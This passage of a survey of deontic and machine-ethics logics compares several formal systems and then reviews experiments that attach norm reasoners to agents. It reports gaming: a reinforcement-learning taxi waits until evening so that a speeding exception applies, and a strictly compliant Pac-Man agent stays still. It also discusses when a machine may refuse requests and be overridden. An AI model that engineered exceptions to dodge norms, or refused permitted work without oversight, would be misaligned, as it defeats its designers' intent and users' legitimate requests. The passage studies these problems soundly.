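The systems covered so far start from written norms. Several other logics in machine ethics start from something else, such as a ranking of possible worlds, the value of an agent's options, or the purpose of an act. This lets some of them represent time, belief and intention, which the deontic argument calculus (DAC) cannot represent, but it also means that some contain no norm that an agent could name when asked what it did wrong.

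### Ranking possible worlds

Preference-based logics rank possible worlds from better to worse. They are called dyadic because their obligation operator has two places. O(B/A) means "if A is the case, B ought to be the case". In 1969, Bengt Hansson proposed that O(B/A) is true when B holds in all the best worlds where A holds. Lennart Åqvist's systems belong to the same tradition.

Jones's case needs only a simple ranking:

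| World | Rank |
|---|---|
| Jones goes and tells | Best |
| Jones goes without telling | Second |
| Jones stays and does not tell | Second |
| Jones stays and tells | Worst |

Jones ought to go because she goes in the best world. In the best world where she goes, she tells her neighbours, and in the best world where she stays at home, she does not. All three norms are therefore true together, even if she stays at home. The logic keeps the duty she violated, unlike DAC with its constraint.

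Jones ought not to tell *if* she stays at home, and she is staying at home, but the logic doesn't let us conclude that she ought not to tell. An unconditional duty depends on the best worlds of all, where Jones goes and tells, so the logic derives an unconditional duty to tell. Engesser and Ciabattoni cite this difficulty with factual detachment as a weakness of preference-based logics.

A user can get around it by putting every settled fact into the condition and acting only on duties that hold under that condition. This gives Jones the right advice, but someone has to decide which facts are settled, as with the constraints in input/output logic.

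Horty pointed out a second problem, caused by exceptions. Table manners forbid eating with your fingers, except when you are served asparagus. In the logic, nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds, but people do in the best worlds where asparagus is served. It follows that the best worlds contain no asparagus, so you ought not to be served any.

### Separating the normal from the ideal

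In April 2026, Parent proposed a semantics that avoids this result by ranking worlds once by how normal they are and once by how good they are. The designer supplies the norms and statements about what is normally the case, such as "normally, there is no asparagus". One world is at least as good as another if every norm it violates is also violated by the other.

A norm does not count as violated where a more specific norm overrides it. The specific norm overrides the general one only if the two conflict, the specific norm has the narrower condition, and that condition does not itself breach the general norm. Because of the last requirement, "if you kill, kill gently" does not override the ban on killing.

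| World | Normality | Norm violated |
|---|---|---|
| No asparagus, no fingers | Normal | None |
| No asparagus, fingers | Normal | The general norm |
| Asparagus, fingers | Exceptional | None |
| Asparagus, no fingers | Exceptional | The asparagus norm |

In Parent's semantics, O(B/A) is true if at least one of the most normal worlds with A and B is better than, or not comparable with, each of the most normal worlds with A but not B. The general ban holds because the first row is better than the second. The duty to eat asparagus with your fingers holds because the third row is better than the fourth. There is no duty to avoid asparagus, because the third row is as good as the first.

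Without the normality ranking, the third row would count against the first, and the general ban would disappear even at meals without asparagus. Deontic logicians call this "drowning". Nobody could then check compliance with the ban, as with the duty that DAC loses in Jones's case.

Parent's rule also allows dilemmas. Each of Smith's two options violates one norm, so neither resulting world is better. Under Hansson's rule, something is a duty only if it holds in both worlds, so Smith has only a duty to do one or the other. Parent's rule yields both duties, but no duty to do both, since no available world has him doing both.

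These two answers resemble the sceptical and credulous answers of constrained input/output logic. Parent proves that Hansson's rule gives exactly the same duties as sceptical reasoning in that logic if the norms determine the ranking and there are no normality statements. Each norm must also be rewritten so that its condition excludes every case where a more specific norm overrides it. For his own rule, Parent proves only one direction, that every duty accepted by sceptical reasoning also holds under the rule.

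The result makes progress on uniting preference-based and norm-based logics, which Horty had described as an open problem. However, it uses the strongest input/output system, so a designer who leaves out throughput can't rely on the match. The semantics also ranks norms only by specificity, which doesn't resolve the self-driving car's dilemma.

### Testing a logic by machine

A designer might not notice that two harmless-looking norms imply the duty to avoid asparagus. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework for finding such consequences with automated tools. It translates deontic logics into higher-order logic, which allows statements about properties as well as things. A sentence becomes a property that possible worlds can have or lack, and "ought" becomes an operation on such properties. Existing theorem provers can then work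 with the result.

The translation is difficult but has to be done only once for each logic. After that, a user can make small changes to the logic and see what follows. A designer could enter the table manners, check whether they forbid asparagus, and try another definition of "ought" if they do. This seems especially useful in a field with no agreed logic.

LogiKEy can show what a theory implies, but the designer still has to judge whether the implication is acceptable. It also doesn't yet fully cover Parent's semantics. Provers can handle the basic preference logic, but Parent lists automating the part that withdraws conclusions as an open problem.

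### What an agent sees to

A ranking of worlds doesn't show which agent brings about an outcome. If a car slides into another lane on a slippery road, the lane change happens, but the car doesn't ensure it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, distinguish four statements: the car will change lanes, it can, it sees to it that it does, and it ought to. To represent all four, they use Horty's dominance act utilitarianism, which is one of the STIT logics, named after "sees to it that".

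Time in this logic is a tree that branches towards the future. Each complete path through the tree is a history, and each history has a numerical value. An action rules out some histories but usually leaves several open, because the outcome also depends on other agents. The definitions build on each other:

1. An agent sees to it that A if A holds in every history that its action leaves open.
2. One action dominates another if it is better regardless of what the other agents do.
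3. An action is optimal if no available action dominates it.
4. An agent ought to see to it that A if every optimal action guarantees A.

Suppose that the car with an emergency vehicle behind it can move right or stay put, and that the cyclist beside it may brake or keep going. The values might be:

| Car's action | Cyclist brakes | Cyclist keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Move right | 10 | 0 |
| Stay put | 5 | 5 |

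Neither action dominates the other, so both are optimal and the car has no duty either way. Under a worst-case rule, the car would stay where it is. Dominance gives clear guidance only when one action is better whatever the cyclist does, which may be rare in traffic.

The logic handles some violations well. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, tests it on the cottage rules, which ban fences but require any fence to be white. The owner can choose an unpainted fence (value 7), a white fence (8) or no fence (9), so no fence is best. For the conditional duty, the logic compares only the histories with a fence, and the white fence has the higher value.

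This works only while the owner can still avoid having a fence. Once every remaining history contains a fence, the logic makes having one obligatory, which contradicts the duty not to have one. Jones's duty to help has the same problem once the afternoon is over. Shea-Blymyer objects that people can reason about norms they cannot meet, and would still paint their fences white.

Dilemmas are also a problem. If returning the weapon and preventing the crime are equally good, Smith ought to do one or the other but has no specific duty to do either. Shea-Blymyer doubts that weighting the obligations would help, because the logic already ranks outcomes and the tie would reappear elsewhere.

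An agent's duty can also differ from what would be best for a group. Shea-Blymyer describes a game in which one player has two left shoes and the other has two right shoes. Each decides how many to give away without knowing what the other will do. Keeping both shoes is always better for an individual player, and if both do so, each gets a payoff of 2. If each gives one away, both have a matching pair and get 3. STIT logics can represent what a group can ensure together, which matters for cars that have to coordinate.

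In this logic, duties follow from the values. A designer therefore tests whether the car's controller has the obligation corresponding to a traffic norm, rather than entering the norm. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas developed the first algorithm for this test and ran it on a highway-driving controller from earlier research.

They also formalised part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that Intel proposed for self-driving cars. The rules forbid aggressive driving but permit assertive driving. The formal version implies that a car may facilitate an accident, which is good evidence that formalising rules can expose faults in them.

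Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also prove when duties persist over time. For example, if you ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow and you don't go today, you ought to go tomorrow. DAC cannot express such duties because its facts and obligations have no dates.

### Intentions and double effect

STIT logics represent what an agent does but not what it intends. The deontic cognitive event calculus adds operators for knowledge, belief, desire and intention to a logic of events and their effects. Each operator specifies an agent and a time, so K(a, t, φ) means that agent a knows φ at time t. The statement φ can be about another agent's beliefs.

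In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) use the calculus to formalise this doctrine, which allows an action with both good and bad effects only if the harm is a side effect and the good sufficiently outweighs it. They choose the doctrine partly because experiments suggest that moral judgments follow it regardless of which ethical theory people hold.

The standard illustration is a runaway trolley heading for five people. A bystander could divert it onto a side track, where it would kill one person, or push a man into its path, which would stop it and kill him. Suppose the bystander intends only to save the five.

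| Condition | Divert | Push |
|---|---|---|
| The action is not forbidden | Met | Met, unless a norm forbids pushing |
| Its net utility exceeds a threshold γ | Met | Met |
| The agent intends at least one good effect | Met | Met |
| The agent intends no bad effect | Met | Met |
| No bad effect is a means to a good one | Met | Not met |

For the second condition, the calculus adds the utility of everything the action starts, subtracts the utility of everything it ends, and repeats this for each moment up to a chosen horizon. If the danger to the five has a utility of −5 and the death −1, both actions give −1 − (−5) = 4 at each moment. The table assumes that γ is lower than the total.

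Only the last condition separates the two actions. To test whether a harm is a means, one removes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the harm and checks whether the good effect still follows. Diverting the trolley still saves the five when the person on the side track is removed, so that person's death is not a means. The man's death is a means, because without him there is nobody to stop the trolley.

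Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that the test is imperfect. It gives odd results when the two effects involve the same object, because removing that object makes the second effect impossible whether or not the first was a means to it. Two of their printed formulas also don't match their explanations. The first condition has one negation too many, and the test for means keeps the statements it should remove.

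They describe a further condition, that the agent would rather not have to act at all, but leave it out of the formal version because it requires difficult reasoning about what would otherwise have happened.

The doctrine of double effect gives the self-driving car little guidance. If the car moves right, the ambulance gets through, but the cyclist may get hurt. The harm is not a means, since the ambulance would get through even if there were no cyclist, and the car need not intend it. Whether the move is permissible therefore depends on the first two conditions, which rule it out only if a norm forbids it or the utilities count heavily against it. The doctrine also determines only which actions are permissible, so if it allows two, the agent needs another way to choose between them.

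A designer can use the doctrine to build a new agent or to check an existing one. Checking is attractive because the agent may be a neural network or a planner, as long as it exposes the information that the conditions require. That information may be hard to supply. One can inspect a planner's goals, but it is much less clear what would count as a neural network's intention.

The calculus runs on a theorem prover called ShadowProver. Treating "believes" or "ought" as an ordinary predicate is fast but soon leads to contradictions, while encoding all the rules for these operators in first-order logic is accurate but very slow. ShadowProver temporarily replaces each statement containing such an operator with a simple symbol, calls a first-order prover, then applies the operators' rules and repeats. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler,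 2019) reports that researchers have also used the calculus to model virtue ethics and weakness of will. The paper only sketches an algorithm for automating some of the calculus's proofs.

### Norms as filters

*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) encodes written norms in answer-set programming (ASP). It uses ordinary constraints, which every answer set must satisfy, whereas Hatschka and colleagues used weak constraints. An obligation to go rules out any answer set that doesn't include going, but it can't be used to conclude that anyone goes.

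A plain filter can't represent a violation, because if Jones stays at home, it rejects everything. Gupta and colleagues therefore let certain facts switch a constraint off. Their program for Jones amounts to this:

1. Reject any answer set in which she does not go, unless the program can prove that she stays at home.
2. Reject any answer set in which she goes and does not tell.
3. Reject any answer set in which she stays at home, unless it also states that she does not tell.
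4. Jones stays at home.

The only remaining answer set is the expected one, in which she stays at home and does not tell. But if we remove line 4 and let the solver try every combination, two answer sets remain. In one she goes and tells, and in the other she stays at home and does not tell. The program accepts both, although the second breaks her duty to help, so an agent that used it for planning would have no reason to go.

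In Gupta and colleagues' longest example, someone borrows a friend's car and ought to return it by noon with roughly the same battery charge. In one version, the borrower falls ill at 8:00 and returns the car at 14:00, with the charge down from 200 to 195. The solver, s(CASP), reports the failure to return the car by noon and prints a proof tracing it to the illness. DAC's inapplicability arguments also explain why a norm does not apply, but s(CASP) produces its explanation automatically.

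The method works less well when there is no excuse. If a healthy borrower returns the car late out of laziness, the constraint stays on and the program has no answer set. From this, the borrower can tell that something is wrong but not what to do next. A programmer could switch the constraint off for every late return, as in Jones's case, but the program would then treat laziness and illness alike.

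Dilemmas require similar foresight from the programmer. In Jean-Paul Sartre's example, a student ought to join the French Resistance and also ought to stay at home with his mother. Gupta and colleagues write each duty so that it no longer applies once the other is fulfilled, which produces two answer sets, much like Smith's two extensions. The conflict would not appear if the programmer had not anticipated it, whereas in DAC it emerges from the norms themselves.

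### Judging an act with its purpose

All of these systems need someone to supply norms, values or utilities. In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) tries to reduce this dependence by using Kant's principle that you should act only on a maxim you could will to become a universal law. A maxim combines an act with a purpose, in the form "I will do this in order to achieve that".

Philosophers disagree about what makes a maxim fail. Olson adopts the view that it fails if the act would no longer achieve its purpose in a world where everyone with that purpose acted in the same way. In the main example, Karli considers falsely promising to repay Jan in order to get money to travel. The proof that this is impermissible goes roughly as follows:

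1. Karli wills that everyone who wants money to travel makes a false promise to get it.
2. Someone else wants money to travel, so that person makes a false promise.
3. People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones, so nobody believes them.
4. A promise brings in money only if the other person believes it, so Karli's promise will not work.
5. Karli also wills her own maxim, which means that she takes her promise to be a way of getting the money.

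Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other. None of the premises states that lying is wrong, so the moral conclusion comes from the test and from assumptions about how promises work.

Considering purposes also lets the logic distinguish a surgeon from a murderer with a knife. Killing a rival candidate to get a job securely would not work if everyone did it, because someone might then kill you for the job. Cutting a willing patient to save their life would still work if everyone did it. A system with the bare norm "do not harm" would need an exception for surgery.

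The result depends heavily on the assumptions, though. Under line 3, a single false promise anywhere destroys all trust in promises, which is plainly untrue. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional lies and plans to add expressions such as "most" and "few".

The result also depends on how the maxim describes the act. A murderer's maxim may pass if it describes the act as destroying a collection of cells. Olson concedes that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgment, so the logic reduces the need for human judgment but does not remove it.

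The logic also gives an odd account of the duty to help others. A policy of never helping anyone, in order to have more leisure, fails because nobody survives without help. Olson concludes that Karli must help someone. But duties in this logic include purposes, so the proof yields a duty to help someone *in order to have leisure time*, which Kant would hardly recognise as a moral motive.

A program may also be unable to confirm that an agent's act is permissible. An act is permissible only if no contradiction follows, and no program can establish this in every case because the logic includes first-order logic. A program can show that an act is wrong by finding a contradiction, but if there is none, the search may never end.

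Olson leaves conditions out of maxims so that people can't tailor a maxim to get the verdict they want. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the logic can't express Jones's norms, two of which depend on whether she goes.

### The same questions for each system

The tables below compare these systems with DAC, defeasible deontic logic and the weighted violations of Engesser and Ciabattoni. LogiKEy has no row because its answers depend on the logic a user puts into it. "Unknown" marks questions that the works above leave open.

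| System | Survives Jones's case | Tolerates a dilemma | Detaches duties from facts | Names the violated norm | Chooses the norm to break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAC | Yes, but loses the violated duty | Yes | Yes | Partly: names norms that cannot be applied | No |
| Defeasible deontic logic | Yes, if it separates duties from facts | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it separates duties from facts | Yes, given a ranking |
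| Weighted violations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by weight |
| Hansson's best worlds | Yes | No | No | No | Only through the ranking of worlds |
| Parent's two rankings | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Only by specificity |
| STIT | Only while she can still go | No | Only from settled facts | No | Only through the values of histories |
| Event calculus | Yes, according to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No |
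| Deontic logic in ASP | Yes | Only if the programmer foresees it | Yes | Yes, if the program includes an excuse | No |
| Kantian logic | Cannot express it | Unknown | No conditional norms | Names the maxim that fails | No |

The complexity listed for DAC in the next table comes from its match with constrained input/output logic. For defeasible deontic logic, Gupta and colleagues cite an ASP implementation that Governatori published in 2024. Engesser and Ciabattoni's NP-completeness result covers their logic without beliefs. They conjecture that the logic with beliefs is PSPACE-complete, which would probably make it harder.

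| System | Action | Time | Belief | Complexity | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAC | No | No | No | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy | Unknown for DAC; *rio* for input/output logic |
| Defeasible deontic logic | No | No | No | Polynomial | ASP implementation |
| Weighted violations | As choices | No | Yes | NP-complete without beliefs | MaxSAT translation, not yet implemented |
| Hansson's best worlds | No | No | No | At most the second level, if norms determine the ranking | Theorem provers, through LogiKEy |
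| Parent's two rankings | No | No | No | Unknown | Not yet automated |
| STIT | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown | Model checker |
| Event calculus | Yes | Yes | Yes | Undecidable | ShadowProver |
| Deontic logic in ASP | As ordinary facts | As ordinary facts | No | Unknown | s(CASP) |
| Kantian logic | Yes | No | As ordinary facts | Undecidable | Unknown |

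## What happened when agents used these reasoners

Researchers have connected several norm reasoners to agents, mostly in games and small simulations. No one appears to have published a test of DAC or its extensions in an agent, so the evidence comes from related systems.

### From a state to a verdict

An agent's sensors produce readings such as coordinates or pixels, but a norm's condition is a sentence such as "there is a cyclist on the right". A designer therefore has to supply a labelling function, which lists the sentences that are true in the agent's current state.

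In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori introduced the normative supervisor. It works with agents that use reinforcement learning, which means that they learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, describes how it reaches a verdict:

1. The labelling function turns the current state into facts.
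2. The supervisor combines these facts with norms written in defeasible deontic logic, where a stronger rule can block a weaker one.
3. It adds constraints under which the agent can take only one action at a time, so a duty to take one action forbids all the others.
4. A theorem prover called SPINdle derives which actions are forbidden.
5. The supervisor removes those actions, and the agent picks the most promising one that is left.

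The supervisor repeats this at every step, which is practical because the time needed to derive the conclusions grows only in proportion to the size of the problem.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) uses argument graphs instead of a theorem prover. The arguments come from models of several stakeholders, as in the Jiminy advisor, but Alcaraz uses them to assess what the agent has just done rather than to recommend its next action.

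Suppose a self-driving taxi has stopped on a city road beside an almost empty car park, and a norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's model contains the argument that the vehicle is a taxi, which attacks the norm. The law enforcement model contains the argument that there is a parking space nearby, which attacks the company's argument. The grounded extension therefore contains the norm, so the taxi has violated it.

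Of the agents described here, Alcaraz's is the most similar to DAC. The norm is a node in the graph, and an argument that attacks it has the same function as an inapplicability argument in DAC. But a designer writes each attack by hand in Alcaraz's system, whereas DAC derives attacks from conflicts between norms and constraints.

### Filtering actions and penalising them

A filter can't help an agent plan ahead. Neufeld gives the example of a car whose route crosses private land it must not enter. If the supervisor intervenes only at the boundary, the car has to turn back, even though it could have taken a different route from the start.

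Neufeld therefore also uses the supervisor during training. The agent receives a penalty whenever the prover shows that an action is forbidden, and it learns to estimate each action's future reward and future penalties separately. It then either adds the two estimates, with a weight on the penalties, or uses reward only to choose among the most compliant actions.

Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which ways of behaving are most compliant. Doubling the penalty doubles the expected total penalty for every way of behaving, so their order stays the same. This only partly avoids the problem of choosing weights, because if an agent adds its estimates of penalty and reward, someone still has to decide how much the penalties count against the reward.

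The test used a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man. The player eats food pellets and avoids a ghost, but after eating a special power pellet, the player can eat the ghost for 200 extra points. Neufeld's norms require Pac-Man to be benevolent. Eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person. The agents trained on 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games:

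| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for reward only | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Trained for reward only, with filter | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Trained with penalties | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Trained with penalties, with filter | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Both ways of combining reward and penalties gave the same results. The filter alone protected the ghost but ruined the agent's play, probably because the agent had learned a strategy that relied on eating the ghost. With penalties alone, the agent still ate about one ghost every seven games. Using the filter and penalties together worked best. The agent ate only one ghost, by accident, when Pac-Man and the ghost collided just as Pac-Man ate the power pellet.

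Neufeld also tried a larger Pac-Man maze with two ghosts. Over 1,000 test games, an agent trained only for reward ate about 1,669 ghosts. The filter reduced this to 43, penalties to 34, and both together to 21. An agent that put compliance strictly first stayed at its starting position, where it could not violate any norms.

### When no action complies

When the filter would remove every action, the 2021 supervisor scores each action by how much of the set of norms it violates and allows only those that violate the least.

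Alcaraz's taxi follows a similar principle. It keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations and then picks the one with the highest expected reward. In one example, the taxi has to pick up a nearby customer in a city with a speed limit of 50 km/h:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive to the parking space at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
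| Drive to the parking space at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive to the parking space at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h. If only the first and last actions were available, it would stop on the road, because the basic version counts all violations equally. A designer can add weights or a ranking of the norms.

Neufeld's penalties work poorly for contrary-to-duty obligations. An agent in Jones's position must choose one of three actions: go to help, stay at home quietly, or stay at home and tell the neighbours she is coming. Because she can take only one, the duty to go forbids both ways of staying at home. Neufeld's encoding derives this ban by strict rules, which defeat the contrary-to-duty norm to keep quiet if she stays. Both ways of staying at home then carry the same penalty, so the agent can't learn that keeping quiet is better. Neufeld suggests graded penalties as a possible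 remedy.

Agents also receive no penalty for violating a norm that a stronger norm overrides. Neufeld thinks this is right for a parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital. It is less appropriate if the agent caused the conflict between the norms, since it has no reason to avoid causing similar conflicts in future.

### Creating an exception on purpose

Alcaraz observed a related problem in the taxi experiments. The taxi had to pick up a passenger and take them to a building on a 10 × 10 grid. The norms prohibited speeding, driving on the pavement and stopping on the road, though the last had an exception for taxis. After two million training steps, the taxi scored 77 points in the first version. The highest possible score without a violation was 79.

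In the second version, waiting before the pick-up carried no penalty. The taxi reached the highest compliant score, 140.5, but it did so by waiting until evening, when a taxi with a passenger counted as running late and was exempt from the speed limit.

Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*. Similarly, a tram that may speed only when behind schedule could wait at a stop to pick up more passengers and then speed to make up the time. Distinguishing exceptions from violations does not prevent this behaviour, because the tram does qualify for the exception when it speeds.

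Alcaraz addresses this by tracking who is responsible for an exception to a norm. An agent is responsible if another available action would have made the exception less likely. If a responsible agent later does what the norm would otherwise forbid, that action counts against it.

Alcaraz tested three versions of a remedy for norm avoidance on six small decision problems. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one. The simplest version of the remedy succeeded in four, and a version that also makes the agent prefer fully compliant routes to a goal succeeded in five. The last version succeeded in all six because it also lets the agent use an exception if it had a legitimate reason for meeting the exception's conditions. For example, a household's energy system may buy from the national grid only if it has taken less than it needs from a shared pool. The system may use this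 exception if it took less to leave energy for its neighbours, but taking less merely to qualify would be norm avoidance.

This is limited evidence that the remedy would work in practice. Each problem has only a few states and no randomness, and Alcaraz decided which behaviour counted as correct. The last two versions also need a person to specify the agent's goals in advance, or a program to find them.

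### Keeping a commitment while helping others

An agent can also change its plan while carrying it out. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares five types of agent that can do this to different degrees. Their norms are hand-written preferences between states, and they don't use a theorem prover.

Each agent controls a rescue vehicle on a 20 × 20 grid with five victims and five 4 × 4 hazard zones. A user assigns one victim to the agent, which has 45 time units to reach them. The vehicle holds two people, so the agent may have room for someone else. Entering a hazard zone violates a norm.

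An agent that respects the norm checks each step before taking it. If another step would lead to a better state by the norm's standard, the agent takes that step instead. Otherwise, it continues with its plan.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran every agent on the same 1,000 random scenarios under two conditions. Entering a hazard cell took five extra units of time in one condition and no extra time in the other. The table gives results for the second:

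| Agent | Respects the hazard norm | Makes detours for other victims | Rescued the assigned victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | Never | 100% |
| Utilitarian | No | If utility increases | 63.3% |
| Deontic | Yes | Never | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | If utility increases | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | If utility increases and the assigned rescue can still succeed | 81.1% |

The three agents that respect the norm never entered a hazard zone. The dutiful agent rescued 1.54 people per scenario on average, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent, which often abandoned its assigned victim. Obeying the norm helped the assigned victim only when hazards also slowed agents down. In that case, the amoral agent's success rate fell to 72.6%, while the deontic agent's was 81.3%.

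Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that preserving commitments is a separate part of moral decision-making. The comparison between the last two agents supports this, but the utility calculation exaggerates the difference because it stops when the agent picks up the extra victim. It includes the 50 points gained for the pick-up and the few lost for the time, but not the death of an assigned victim later because of the detour. A utilitarian agent that looked further ahead would avoid many of these detours.

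The deontic and dutiful agents also failed in about 19% of scenarios. Five randomly placed hazard zones would cover a little under a fifth of the grid, so most of these failures probably occurred when an assigned victim was inside a zone. The agents left these victims there even when entering would have taken no extra time. A norm conflicts here with a duty to rescue someone, and neither agent can decide that the rescue matters more.

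### A fixed ranking for a language-model agent

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system that keeps a language-model agent running for weeks and logs its decisions. The system checks the agent's actions in two stages. First, a language model scores a proposed action on features such as whether it exposes internal information, and the system combines these scores into a number between 0 and 1. By default, the action goes ahead if the number is below 0.35. Otherwise, the system consults what Brady calls a normative calculus.

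Each statement in the calculus has a level, a strength and a mark for whether it is possible. There are 14 levels, including ethical (the highest), legal, professional and operational. The strengths are "required", "ought" and "indifferent". The calculus compares every statement that describes the request with every commitment that the operator has given the agent, using these rules in order:

1. An impossible statement has no force.
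2. An indifferent statement has no force.
3. Nothing can override an ethical commitment that is required.
4. The statement at the higher level wins.
5. At the same level, the stronger statement wins.
6. Otherwise, the two are compatible.

Eight further rules determine from the results whether the action may go ahead, the agent must revise it, or the system blocks it. The log lists every rule the calculus used.

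These comparisons depend only on levels, strengths and possibility, so the calculus, unlike DAC, never checks whether the contents of two statements conflict.

In the first of Brady's two worked examples, someone asks the agent to send an unreviewed report to a client, and the system blocks the request because a legal commitment outranks it. In the second, someone asks for research on European AI regulation. The same commitment outranks this request too, but the system allows it, on the grounds that the blocking rule applies only when a request *overrides* a legal commitment. If the rule works that way, it should not have blocked the report either. The practical damage is limited because a harmless request would normally pass the first stage and never reach the calculus.

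Brady tested the calculus on all 7,056 pairs of the 84 possible kinds of statement. It gave a result for every pair, repeated tests of a pair gave the same result, and making a statement stronger never put it in a worse position.

The published counts nevertheless suggest a fault. The first rule should settle the three quarters of pairs in which at least one statement is impossible, but it settled only half of all pairs. The counts for the other rules fit a program that checks whether the request is impossible but not whether the agent's commitment is. A commitment that the agent could not keep might then still block a request. Brady's tests would not detect this fault, because a program can omit the check on commitments and still give complete and consistent results.

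Brady also ran the system for 23 days with a single operator. Its safety checks assessed 4,835 actions, called for 594 revisions and rejected 1,208 actions. Brady attributes the high number of interventions to development work during the run, such as adjusting the thresholds. Brady did not test whether the calculus made the agent safer and does not claim that it did.

### Who writes the facts and norms

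All these systems depend on what their designers write down, and a single line can reverse an agent's behaviour. When Neufeld added a norm that permits eating the blue ghost, the agents trained with penalties went back to eating 0.851 ghosts per game, as many as the agent trained only for reward. They responded correctly to the permission, but an exception added by mistake could do serious harm in the same way.

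A correct norm can also have no effect. In the larger maze, Neufeld permitted eating the blue ghost but not the orange one:

| Agent | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for reward only, with filter | 0.831 | 0 |
| Trained with penalties | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Trained with penalties, after the fix | 0.813 | 0.020 |

The agent trained with penalties ignored the permission because its description of the maze included the number of nearby ghosts but not their colours. It could not learn to treat the two ghosts differently, although the prover did so correctly. Describing each ghost separately fixed this. The filter did not have this problem because it applied the norms directly to each state. Neufeld notes that finding the right features takes manual work and may not be feasible in complex settings.

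Other gaps come from the wording of a norm. Hatschka and colleagues rebuilt the supervisor with answer-set programming and again tested it on Pac-Man. Banning Pac-Man from moving into a ghost is not enough, because a ghost can move into a stationary Pac-Man, who then eats it. They therefore also banned Pac-Man from stopping where this could happen, but acknowledge that he may still eat a ghost.

Alcaraz suggests that one designer write as many facts as possible without guessing their purpose, and that whoever models a stakeholder decide which facts matter to which norm. Alcaraz also presents a program that learns the exceptions to a known norm from records of behaviour. The program would save effort, but because people often break norms, it could mistake a common violation for an exception. Alcaraz makes a similar objection to another method, which assumes that nobody in the data breaks the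 rules.

Language models could take over some of this work. Pardo, van der Torre and Yu propose using them for stakeholders' rules, and Alcaraz mentions them as one way to extract facts from images or text. None of the experiments described here measured how accurately a language model translates norms into logic.

In Springdrift, if the language model gives a harmful email a low score, the email goes out and the calculus never runs. The level assigned to a request also affects the outcome. A request outranks a professional commitment if it is encoded as legal, but loses to it if encoded as operational. The calculus always gives the same verdict for the same encoding, but this consistency does not correct a wrong encoding.

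### When a machine may refuse

Smith's duty to return the weapon raises a question that also applies to machines: when should an agent refuse what somebody is entitled to ask of it? Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a machine which always obeys may be unsafe, but that refusing is responsible only under certain conditions:

- The machine knows when a request is worth questioning, since checking every request would be inefficient.
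- It gives reasons that justify the refusal.
- People can override the refusal in appropriate cases.
- Someone keeps track of the security risks and of who becomes liable after an override.

They propose that the machine check whether a request is feasible, then whether it is safe, then whether it violates a norm, and finally whether it is efficient. The reason for refusing determines whether the user can insist:

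| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| It endangers the user | Yes |
| It endangers other people or the surroundings | No |
| It would damage the machine | In an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency |

Users can accept risks to themselves, but a worker standing near an industrial robot has not agreed to any risk. For norms, Slavkovik and colleagues treat the machine as a tool that extends a person's will, so it may break a norm on a person's orders if that person understands that it is a violation and accepts liability. For example, a passenger who needs to get to hospital could have a robot taxi make an illegal U-turn.

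The rules don't fit all of the examples. A robot guide dog refuses to cross because a driver is running a red light. Slavkovik and colleagues first say that the owner should not be able to override this refusal, but the table lets users override a refusal that protects only themselves. Another robot refuses to send phishing emails because doing so is immoral. According to the table, a user who accepted liability could make it send them, although the recipients have no more say than the worker beside the industrial robot. The limit on endangering others should arguably also cover other serious harms to them.

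Slavkovik and colleagues also say that an agent that refuses because of norms should identify those norms and explain why they exist, and that a justification should show why no other decision was possible. DAC's arguments could provide some of these reasons, but the purpose of a norm would have to come from elsewhere, such as the values in Bench-Capon and Modgil's method.

An agent that has learned from penalties is further from this standard, because it has learned a set of numbers. Alcaraz proposes removing the stakeholders' models from the taxi after training, partly to keep the stakeholders' information private, and reconnecting them if there is an accident. Investigators could then work out which norms applied at the time and which the taxi violated, but they would still have to find out why its training had led it to act as it did.
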